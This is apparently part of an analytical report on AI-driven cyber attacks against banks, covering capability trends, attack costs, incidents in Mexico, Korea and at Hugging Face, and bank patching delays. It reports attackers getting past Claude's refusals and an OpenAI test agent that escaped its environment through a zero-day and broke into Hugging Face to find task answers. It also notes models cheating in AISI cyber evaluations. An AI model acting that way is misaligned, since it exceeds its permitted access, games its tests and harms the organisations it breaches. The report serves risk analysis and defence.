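AISI's estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months uses the short tasks. The length, in expert time, is the one at which a given model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. If *h* is the length today and the trend holds, then after *t* months

length = *h* × 2^(*t* / 4.7)

At this rate, the length grows about 5.9 times in a year, so 16 minutes would become about 94 minutes. Under AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months, it would grow only 2.8 times.

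AISI made the 4.7-month estimate in February 2026, before it had tested Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Both models then beat the trend by a wide margin, but AISI could not say by how much because the tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that AI's attack skills have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the evaluation group METR's figures for general software work.

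All these numbers depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI capped each short task at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text used to measure a model's work, and allowed up to 100 million for the network attack. It later reported that raising such caps changes how fast the best models appear to be improving. AISI also found that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so some of the successes may have depended partly on shortcuts that a real target would not have.

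### What an attack costs

The BIS bulletin estimates that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 cloud prices, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview and about a fifth as much on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5. On the cheapest models, such as DeepSeek, it could cost as little as $50 to $100.

These are prices per attempt, and an attacker cares about the price of a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so

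cost per success = cost per attempt / *p*

At Mythos Preview's success rate of six in ten on the simulated network, the expected cost of a successful attack is $5,000 / 0.6 to $10,000 / 0.6, or about $8,300 to $16,700. The formula can't be used for a model that never finishes, because *p* is zero. The bulletin's $50 figure is the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

ExploitGym's results show that the price per attempt can be misleading. Each cost per success below is the average cost per case times 898, divided by the number of successes.

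| Model | Cost per attempt | Successes out of 898 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $34.55 | 120 | about $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.43 | 54 | about $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $21.76 | 15 | about $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $6.39 | 4 | about $1,435 |

GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, costs less than a fifth as much as GPT-5.5 per attempt but more than five times as much per working exploit. If each attempt cost the same with defences on, GPT-5.5's cost per working exploit would rise to around $1,500, still far less than three weeks' pay for a specialist.

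The bulletin's estimates may also be too high. AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the newer GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The bulletin puts the cost of an Opus model at "a fifth as much" as Mythos Preview, which implies $1,000 to $2,000 per run. A likely reason for the gap is that an agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and developers charge far less for repeated text. If a Mythos Preview run costs five times as much as an Opus run, it would cost about $425 by AISI's accounting, and each success would cost about $700.

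Ten failures do not prove that a cheap model can never succeed. A model with a true success rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly fail all ten, yet at $1.19 an attempt, each success would cost only about $1,190 on average. This calculation assumes that every attempt has some chance of success. If the model always gets stuck at the same step because it can't do what the step requires, more attempts won't help.

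### Who can use the models

Most attackers cannot freely use the systems that produced these scores. The testers ran the American models with their safeguards off, under special agreements with the developers. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88% of cases, and it made no progress on an exploit in the rest. The public version of Mythos 5.1, called Fable 5.1, passes suspicious requests to an older and weaker model on most interfaces. Anthropic says its safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to get around.

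Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run a copy on private machines and remove its safeguards. A developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Banks therefore have roughly as much time to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6 from four months earlier, and got about as far in simulated networks as Opus 4.5 from seven months earlier. At that lag, counting from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that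 its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Cheng and colleagues had expected models of that level to be widely available between November 2026 and May 2027.

A stronger open-weight model followed almost at once. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights, TechInformed reported. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the 32-step network in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

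On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 gained full control for none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. So how far open-weight models lag depends on the stage of the attack. An open-weight model completed the simulated network attack once, little more than three months after Mythos Preview was announced. But Kimi K3 fell far short of Mythos Preview's 21 in building exploits from a patch, the stage that matters most to a bank's patching schedule.

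### One way in

The BIS bulletin argues that costs may favour attackers because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one route in.

Suppose a bank has 500 systems that outsiders can reach, and a determined attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking into each one this month. If the chances are independent, the probability that the attacker gets into at least one system is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If AI doubles the chance for each system to 0.2%, that probability rises to about 63%. To get back to 39%, the bank would have to halve the risk on all 500 systems or make 250 of them unreachable from outside. In practice the chances aren't independent, because many of the systems run the same software, so a single flaw may let the attacker into dozens of them, and the same patch would fix them all.

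The argument is weaker once the attacker is inside the bank's network. The intruder has to take many steps, and the bank needs to catch only one. If the bank had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulation, the intruder would get through about 19% of the time (0.95^32). A model that finished the undefended network in six of ten attempts would then finish about 12% of the time, and at the bulletin's prices each success would cost roughly $43,000 to $86,000 instead of $8,300 to $16,700. A criminal group hoping for a ransom of several million dollars could still afford that, but the bank would catch it in most of its attempts.

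## Has AI been used this way in real attacks?

Attackers have used AI to break into real organisations, including several South Korean banks about three weeks after the BIS paper came out. Much less public evidence supports the paper's central warning, that AI will exploit a new flaw before a bank can patch it. In most of the known cases, AI did a large share of the work, but the attackers got in with stolen credentials or through weaknesses that ordinary security measures could have removed.

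### Nine Mexican government agencies

The criminal campaign that *When machines attack* describes in most detail took place in Mexico. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker broke into nine government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. Gambit Security, which investigated the campaign, found that the attacker relied on two commercial products: Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running software, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. The BIS paper describes a single attacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group.

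Claude did most of the hands-on work inside the agencies' networks, where more than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands. The attackers used GPT-4.1 to analyze the stolen material. A 17,550-line program passed data from 305 internal servers through the model and produced 2,597 reports, which the attackers gave to Claude. A Gambit executive said the reports showed the operator which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

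People still ran the operation and broke into several of the agencies manually. Claude, their main tool, questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to write some programs. Live Science reported that the attackers got around Claude's safeguards in only 40 minutes, although it kept refusing some requests throughout the campaign.

AI made parts of the attack faster, but speed probably didn't decide the outcome. The campaign lasted about seven weeks, and the BIS paper notes that standard controls could have dealt with many of the flaws. These controls include patching, changing passwords, dividing networks into separate zones and monitoring individual machines. If an agency has left a flaw open for months, it hardly matters whether the attacker needs an hour or a week to exploit it. AI seems to have mattered more for the size of the operation,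 because it let one operator go through material from hundreds of servers, a job that would normally take a team of analysts.

Just before the case study, the BIS paper says that "more broadly" Claude Code, which costs about $20 a month at the entry level, carried out an estimated 75% of remote hacking activity. The figure comes from Gambit's report on Mexico, and Live Science gives it as Claude's share of the remote activity in that one campaign. The BIS wording could easily be read as describing cyber attacks in general. A high share is unsurprising because the attackers had chosen Claude Code as their main tool, and the figure doesn't show how many other attackers use Claude Code.

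Nearly all the details come from Gambit, a young company that announced $61 million in funding at about the time it publicised the breach. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the report, according to SC Media. Reports also differ on the number of victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten agencies and a financial institution, but the BIS paper mentions no financial victim. Anthropic confirmed that it had investigated and disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This supports the claim that somebody misused Claude, but not Gambit's estimate of how much they stole.

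### Accounts that Anthropic banned

The BIS authors also use *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE. This gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques, from scouting a target to damaging it.

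They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added and not multiplied, someone who builds working malware can score highly without having attacked anyone. The score helps identify which accounts deserve attention, but the study warns against reading it as a prediction that an attack will succeed.

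The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The BIS paper attributes this rise to AI making sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. Guru and colleagues lean toward the same explanation but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose 300 riskier and 600 less risky attackers misuse Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches half of each group in the first half, riskier accounts make up 150 of the 450 it catches, or 33%. If it then gets better at spotting the riskier group and catches 225 of them and 180 of the others, their share rises to 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

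The accounts' requests offer some evidence of a real change. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues saw 8.9% more cases of attackers using the model to look for user accounts on a system and 6.2% more of automated data theft, both of which usually mean the attacker is already inside. Requests for help with developing tools fell by 12%, and those for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. The shifts are modest, and most attackers still used AI mainly to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used it to develop malware and only 54 to move between machines in a network.

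The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned, because the researchers chose ones with enough detail to analyse. The sample also leaves out attackers who escaped notice and those who used another company's model or a private copy of an open-weight one. The study counts techniques but doesn't time them, so it can't show whether attackers now exploit flaws sooner.

The account with the highest possible score, 100, belonged to a group that Anthropic had caught spying on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries in 2025. The account used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. Unlike the users of those accounts, the group had connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and let it run them, so the model carried out many stages of the attack itself and people stepped in only at a few key moments.

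### The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being told to. The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and its tasks were based on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test. OpenAI had relaxed its normal safeguards to see how much the models could do. According to *When machines attack*, the agent looked for the solutions instead of working through the tasks. It exploited a zero-day in an internal service for downloading software and reached the internet. It then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and used stolen credentials and other flaws to run code on Hugging Face's systems.

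Hugging Face found that the agent had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials but had not altered any public models. Fortune (2026) called the incident "the first significant autonomous AI hack". The 2025 spying group had also let AI run much of its attack, but in that case people had chosen the victims.

Of the cases in the BIS paper, this one is closest to what the paper warns about, because an AI system exploited an unknown flaw outside any exercise. It is still weak evidence of what criminals could do. OpenAI had supplied an unreleased model and a great deal of computing power, and it had relaxed safeguards that ordinary users would have had to get past. Faster patching could not have closed the first flaw, because no patch existed. The Record reported that OpenAI did not disclose how long the agent had access before anyone noticed, so it is unclear how much speed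 mattered at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's defence also depended on AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the language model it uses to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and, according to the BIS paper, finished in hours instead of days. At one minute per event, a person would have needed about 283 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. But when the security team tried leading commercial models for the analysis, the models' safety filters blocked some of it. A bank that plans to investigate attacks with AI should check beforehand that its model will examine malicious code.

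Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests.

### Attacks on banks

A series of break-ins at South Korean financial companies became public on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector and reported that they exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions.

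Most of the victims were customers of two banks. Yegaram Savings Bank lost data on about 40,000 people and Shinhan Bank on about 25,000, according to InternetUA's *Хакери атакували банки за допомогою ШІ* (2026). The data from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. Two other large banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected attempts but confirmed no leaks. As of 6 October, there were no reports of money missing from accounts.

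The evidence that AI was used in the Shinhan attack comes from traces of ARTEX that investigators found on a server connected with the attack. ARTEX is an open-source Chinese-language tool that looks for weaknesses in a system and works out routes into it. InternetUA cautioned that the traces do not prove ARTEX carried out the break-in, and that the authorities had not explained how much the AI did by itself.

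A CrowdStrike report released on 7 October strengthened the link. The attacker mainly ran ARTEX on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model, and also used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate Claude Code sessions, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a security researcher's résumé, first giving a birth date that implied an age of 19 and later giving an age of 26. Police had not established whether the attacker was one person or a group.

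Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, thought AI was very likely involved because the attacks had hit so many firms within days. He told Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, that human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on that scale. His comparison resembles the BIS paper's "weeks to minutes", but Lim was estimating the length of a whole campaign against many firms. The time between finding a flaw and exploiting it could have been much shorter or longer.

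The attackers at Shinhan probably used AI agents to find a way into a service for loan recruiters, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026). Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University said the damage was small because the attackers had targeted supporting networks, which have weaker security than a bank's core systems. In *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, Pape (2026) judged that the apparent failures were in "ordinary cyber hygiene".

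The Korean attacks show that an attacker with widely available tools can use AI against several banks at once, but they don't test the argument about patching. The early accounts identify neither a newly discovered flaw nor a patch that a bank was too slow to install. As of early October, there was no public case in which AI had demonstrably exploited a new flaw at a bank before the bank could fix it. Such a case may have gone unreported or unrecognized, because banks rarely publish the technical details of a break-in and investigators may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit.

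Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found signs that attackers also used AI in an earlier campaign against Brazil's financial sector. In February 2026 the attackers probably got in through an email with a fake résumé attached, so they needed no software flaw at that stage. They then had trouble installing a program to hide their connections and tried nine versions of it in two hours. Unit 42 inferred from this and from file names such as "exploit_creative" that a language model was writing the code. If so, AI let the attackers correct their mistakes quickly once they were inside. They were still careless enough to leave hundreds of their scripts on a server that anyone could open.

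### The argument that the threat is overstated

Sceptics point out that most attackers don't need new exploits. The BIS paper reports the view that weak login checks and known but unpatched flaws still cause most breaches. CrowdStrike (2026) found that intrusions by human operators at financial institutions rose 43% in two years, as attackers exploited trusted user accounts and online business software.

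Some critics have also accused Anthropic of stoking fear to draw attention to its products. The BIS paper cites a count in which the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, compared with 30 times for OpenAI. The count is poor evidence, since a company might use the word often either because its product is dangerous or because it wants publicity. The accusation is also hard to apply to test results from AISI, which does not sell the models. It is a better reason for caution about the case reports, many of which come from AI developers or from companies that sell protection.

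The main reply to the sceptics is that attackers do mostly use old weaknesses, but AI makes those weaknesses easier to exploit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals whom the company linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanning program to search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. The results, together with keys stolen from software developers, gave this attacker a way into most of the organisations the attacker is confirmed to have breached.

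AI helped these criminals use what they found. In one attack, they went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Across the operations in the report, people generally chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic, whose exploit-building model caused the alarm in April, concludes that AI's help throughout an attack is a greater risk than its ability to build exploits at scale. However, the company picked these cases because they were unusual.

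Lower costs can also make new victims worth attacking. Suppose 200 small lenders have left the same old flaw open, and a criminal could expect to take $3,000 from each. If a specialist has to spend $5,000 worth of time adapting the attack to each lender's systems, every attack would lose money. If AI reduces that cost to $500, the criminal could expect a profit of $2,500 per lender, or $500,000 in all.

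Investigators would still record all 200 break-ins as the result of a known, unpatched flaw. So the sceptics can be right about how breaches start even if AI causes many more of them. Settling the matter would require knowing how many breaches would have happened without AI, and nobody has measured that. The BIS paper repeats a CrowdStrike finding that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025, but it doesn't give the number of attacks or define "AI-enabled", and some of those attackers would surely have gone ahead without AI.

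Past breaches are also weak evidence about the newest models. The criminals in Mexico and Korea used weaker ones, and Anthropic found no use of Fable or Mythos models in the cyber attacks it described in September. If criminals get models as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, they may rely more on new flaws. Until then, a bank may gain more from checking its least protected systems, such as a website for loan recruiters, than from patching its best-protected ones hours faster.

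## Why do banks take weeks to fix a flaw?

Banks take a median of 69 days to fix a flaw that attackers have already used somewhere, compared with 87 days across all sectors, according to *Arms Race* (2026) by the credit rating agency Moody's. Installing a patch on one machine may take only minutes. Banks spend the rest of the time finding every machine that needs it, checking that it won't break anything, and waiting for approval and a time when few people are using the system. Staff also have hundreds of other flaws to deal with.

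### One patch, step by step

In the web server example, the software's maker released its patch on 20 March and the bank finished installing it on 10 April. A large bank might have spent the time like this:

| Step | What it protects against | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every affected system | A forgotten server that stays open to attack | 20–22 March | 2 |
| Judge the urgency | Work on minor flaws while a dangerous one waits | 22–23 March | 1 |
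| Test the patch | A patch that breaks something else | 23–28 March | 5 |
| Get approval | A clash with other changes, or a change that nobody can undo | 28–30 March | 2 |
| Wait for a maintenance window | An interruption while customers need the service | 30 March–5 April | 6 |
| Release the patch in stages | The same fault on every server at once | 5–10 April | 5 |
| Prove closure | A failed installation that nobody noticed | 10–12 April | 2 |

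Most of these steps appear in accounts by the consulting firm Deloitte and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Neither says how long each step takes, so the dates are illustrative.

Finding the affected systems is hard because a bank's technology usually combines open-source components, cloud services, other companies' platforms and the bank's own transaction systems. The same flawed server program may run the online banking site and sit inside a product the bank bought for something else. If the bank's inventory leaves out that product, the bank will miss it in every later step too.

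Staff judge how urgent a flaw is by how easily an attacker could reach it and what the affected system does. Software makers often mix security repairs with other updates, so staff also have to work out which updates matter. The ESRB notes that under current practice each flaw needs its own risk assessment, which covers the dangers of both the flaw and the repair. Banks can manage this for a few serious flaws a month, but it becomes a bottleneck when there are hundreds.

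Testing takes time because old banking systems depend on each other. A patch to the web server might change how it passes on logins, which could leave customers able to see their balances but not make payments. The bank therefore has to test the connected systems as well as the server.

Before approving a fix, other teams check that it doesn't clash with their own work and that the bank can reverse it. The bank then waits for a maintenance window, a period when an interruption would do little harm. According to Deloitte, approval chains and fixed windows are necessary, but banks designed them for control rather than continuous repair.

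In the example, the criminals broke in on 2 April, three days after the bank had approved a fully tested patch. Faster testing would not have kept them out, because finishing one step early helps only if the next step can start sooner. If the bank had tested the patch in one day instead of five, it would have waited ten days for the window instead of six and installed the patch on the same date.

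When the window opens, the bank patches a few servers, watches them and then patches the rest. Finally, it scans all of them to confirm that the flaw is gone. The 21 days in the example do not include this scan.

### Old systems, suppliers and rules

Some core banking systems are decades old, and their designers often gave little thought to attacks from the internet. Replacing a core system is a far bigger job than installing a patch. Some banks also run software that its maker no longer supports, so a newly found flaw may never get a patch. The Star's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, says Mythos Preview's findings have put banks under pressure to upgrade old or unsupported technology.

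A bank also can't patch a system that a supplier runs, so it has to wait for the supplier. Deloitte warns that suppliers' notices may arrive too late. When several firms share a system, it may be unclear who decides whether to shut it down. In a 2025 Moody's survey of 228 banks, 94% had agreements that require critical suppliers to report incidents or flaws promptly, though prompt notice doesn't guarantee a prompt repair.

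Open-source components can add more steps. Suppose the flaw is in a free software library that the web server's maker built into its product. The library's maintainers, often a few volunteers, have to fix the flaw first. The server's maker then has to build and test a new version before the bank can begin its own seven steps. The ESRB says that some open-source projects lack the capacity to update their software as fast as people now find flaws in it.

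A patch can take a long time to arrive even when everyone acts responsibly. A researcher who finds a serious flaw customarily tells the software's maker privately and often allows up to 90 days for a repair before making the flaw public. This used to be fairly safe because few other people were likely to find the same flaw in that time, but it is less safe if an attacker can use an AI model to search the same code.

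Banks also have legal and practical duties to keep payments and accounts available. The ESRB says that financial rules require structured processes for managing changes, testing them and assessing their risks, and that these processes may slow defence. It still considers them necessary, because a careless patch can stop a service, just as an attack can.

But such rules are probably not the main reason for slow repair, since banks face stricter rules than most companies and still repair flaws faster than average. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) suggests that closer supervision helps explain why financial institutions leave fewer known flaws open. Supervision may delay individual patches but make banks less likely to forget one. Banks also tend to have better security teams, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

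### How long repairs take

The best-known repair figures come from Verizon and cover all sectors. They use a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. CISA adds a flaw only if there is credible evidence that attackers have used it, so these should be the flaws that organisations fix first.

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Among the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied, the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11.

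The 26% figure counts only flaws that were fully fixed, so it understates how much organisations had repaired. A company that has patched 99 of its 100 servers has not fully fixed the flaw, though an attacker may need only the one left unpatched. CPO Magazine reports that organisations had partly fixed another 58%, which leaves about 16% with no recorded repair.

AI probably did not cause the decline. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that the data are from 2025, before the latest frontier models. Banks and other companies were already falling behind on fixing flaws when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

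The security company Qualys, which supplied some of Verizon's data, blames the volume of work. It counts one flaw on 500 machines as 500 instances. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that instances of listed flaws grew 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35% of its instances were still open, up from 27%.

These figures imply that organisations closed about 216 million instances within four weeks in the earlier year and about 343 million in 2025. They closed 59% more, but the share left open still rose. Some of the growth may reflect more customers or machines in Qualys's data, but that alone would not raise the share left open.

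Abbasi also gives a median repair time of 9 days, unchanged from the year before. Verizon's figure is 43 days, probably because it measures something different. If a company patches half its machines within 9 days and the last one on day 43, the median machine takes 9 days and the full repair takes 43. The last machines cause most of the delay, and about 9% of instances stayed open with no sign of a repair.

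Moody's has the most useful data on how long banks take to fix flaws. Its affiliate Bitsight scans organisations' systems from outside, over the internet, and records when it first sees a flaw and when the flaw disappears. Moody's used two years of scans of about 9,500 companies and public bodies whose debt it rates. Half of the listed flaws at banks were still visible after 69 days, more than three times the 21 days that CISA recommends for most of them.

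In an average month of 2025, fewer than a third of banks had a listed flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days. The share varied by country and was 41% among financial institutions in Japan. Among the tenth of organisations with the most systems on the internet, 78% had such a flaw, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest.

The 69-day figure covers only internet-facing systems, because Bitsight scans from outside and cannot detect flaws behind a bank's firewall. Even on the systems it can scan, it can detect only about 35% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. Repairs inside the network may well take longer, since banks have the most reason to patch internet-facing systems quickly. The figure is also not an exact repair time, because Bitsight may miss the first days after a flaw appears or keep reporting it for a while after the bank has fixed it.

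By the exposure formula, a bank that takes 69 days to repair a flaw is exposed for 25 days if attackers need 44 days to exploit it, which is the average Moody's cites for 2025. If attackers need an hour, the bank is exposed for almost all 69 days.

### More flaws than before

Software makers and researchers are publishing critical flaws faster than they used to. The BIS bulletin *A Mythos moment?* counts the flaws in a US government database that score at least 9 out of 10 for severity. There were about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, because BIS staff downloaded the data on 18 May.

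The number of new flaws of all severities kept growing. Moody's counted nearly 48,000 in 2025, or about 130 a day. By 9 November 2026 the year's total had reached 93,450, or about 300 a day, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

These counts measure how many flaws are discovered. Most of the flaws had been in the software for some time, so the rise doesn't mean that programs suddenly became more dangerous. According to the BIS bulletin, the counts also depend on how much software exists and how many people look for flaws in it. Still, each published flaw may be one that a bank has to fix and may help an attacker.

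Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the Mythos Preview announcement. A bank's workload did not rise sixfold, because Mozilla bundles many fixes into each release and the bank installs them together. The bulletin leaves open whether the pace of fixes will last. It could fall once AI has found most of the bugs it can find, or stay high if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed.

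Fixes also lag behind discoveries further up the software supply chain, as in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws before attackers do. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's findings in open-source software, which are listed in a public ledger. On 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked "fixed". VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes in two months, and called the numbers damning.

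The comparison is harsher than the evidence supports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, including some whose ledger status had not changed. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of its findings to maintainers, in 680 projects. Maintainers can't be expected to fix flaws that haven't been reported to them, so the fairer rate is 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%, instead of 0.6%.

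Many maintainers also had little time to fix the reported flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,096 reported findings in early September, so more than half the reports were probably less than two months old. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen, who runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, both have a commercial interest in the subject.

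Anthropic describes human checking as "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and judged 94.2% of them valid. That rate is weak evidence about the rest. The findings counted as valid also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix.

Some maintainers have found the reports less reliable. The volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program built into many products, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because it receives so many. CIS's *Security Stagflation* likewise links the closure of some bug-reporting programmes to more reports than people could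 handle.

When developers are slow to fix a flaw in their software, a bank that uses it still has to install the patch later. In November, more than 35,000 entries in the ledger had no published fix, excluding duplicates and findings that Anthropic withdrew. Not all are real flaws, and no bank uses all the software listed, but many of the patches that Glasswing will eventually produce were still unreleased.

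### What firms told the Financial Conduct Authority

In September 2026 the FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, published what firms had told it about using and preparing for frontier AI. Its main finding was that AI was uncovering flaws faster than firms could respond to them. Firms said that experts threw out a large share of what the models produced, but that the real flaws that remained still put heavy pressure on engineers and the teams that approve changes.

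The FCA expects bottlenecks in checking reported flaws, finding engineers to fix them, testing patches, approving emergency changes and proving that the flaws are fixed, while the firm keeps important services running. These are largely the steps in the table above. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the steps that follow take as long as before.

Firms also said that results depended less on the model they used than on factors such as specialist tools, limits on the model's permissions and people who knew the bank's systems. Without these, a model produced many findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm or act on. Some firms had started with small trials to find bottlenecks in their process before using AI more widely.

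Firms also described frontier AI as a stress test of whether they knew what technology they had, who was responsible for each risk and how quickly they could act. Those that already did the basics well seemed better prepared. They still relied on people to set priorities and accept risks. The FCA suggested that senior leaders might need to understand better how much repair work their firms could handle.

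Each part of the review ends with questions for firms. They cover who is responsible for decisions about using AI in cyber security, whether the firm can tell a plausible flaw from an exploitable one, and whether it can make urgent repairs without causing new problems. They also cover whether the firm has checked how its main suppliers are preparing for more flaws and patches.

The FCA says the publication summarises firms' observations and "does not introduce new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations". But the law firm Linklaters expects supervisors to ask banks similar questions.

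The review's evidence is suggestive but limited. It doesn't say how many firms reported each problem or how long their repairs took, and firms talking to their regulator have some reason to stress how difficult the work is. However, The Star's account of large US banks is consistent with the review. Its sources said Mythos Preview was uncovering hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity, and that the extra work could force banks to take systems offline more often.

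The same sources said that banks were sometimes patching within days flaws they might previously have left for weeks. If so, part of the usual delay was a choice. This also counts against Abbasi's view that more staff and better tools can't close the gap, at least for large banks and their most urgent flaws. Qualys sells the automated repair that Abbasi recommends instead. ING, the largest Dutch bank, told S&P Global that it was reviewing how to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it.

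### How a backlog grows

Suppose a bank receives 400 findings a month and can fix 300. The backlog grows by 100 a month and reaches 1,200 after a year. If AI doubles the findings to 800 while capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 6,000 after a year. Doubling the findings makes the backlog five times as large because the bank was already working at full capacity, so every extra finding adds to the backlog.

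Most of that backlog may be harmless. Suppose an attacker could realistically use 2% of the findings to do serious harm. That is 16 of the 800 findings each month, and a bank that can fix 300 a month can easily fix those 16 once it knows which they are. If it chooses what to fix without regard to danger, it will fix only about six of the 16 each month, and after a year the backlog will contain about 120 dangerous flaws.

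The table compares two ways to improve on this. In the third row, the bank sorts its findings by urgency (triage) and marks 90% of the dangerous flaws and 20% of the harmless ones as urgent.

| Approach, with 800 findings a month | Dangerous flaws left after a year |
|---|---|
| Fix 300 a month at random | about 120 |
| Fix 600 a month at random | about 48 |
| Fix 300 a month, urgent ones first, with imperfect triage | at most about 19 |
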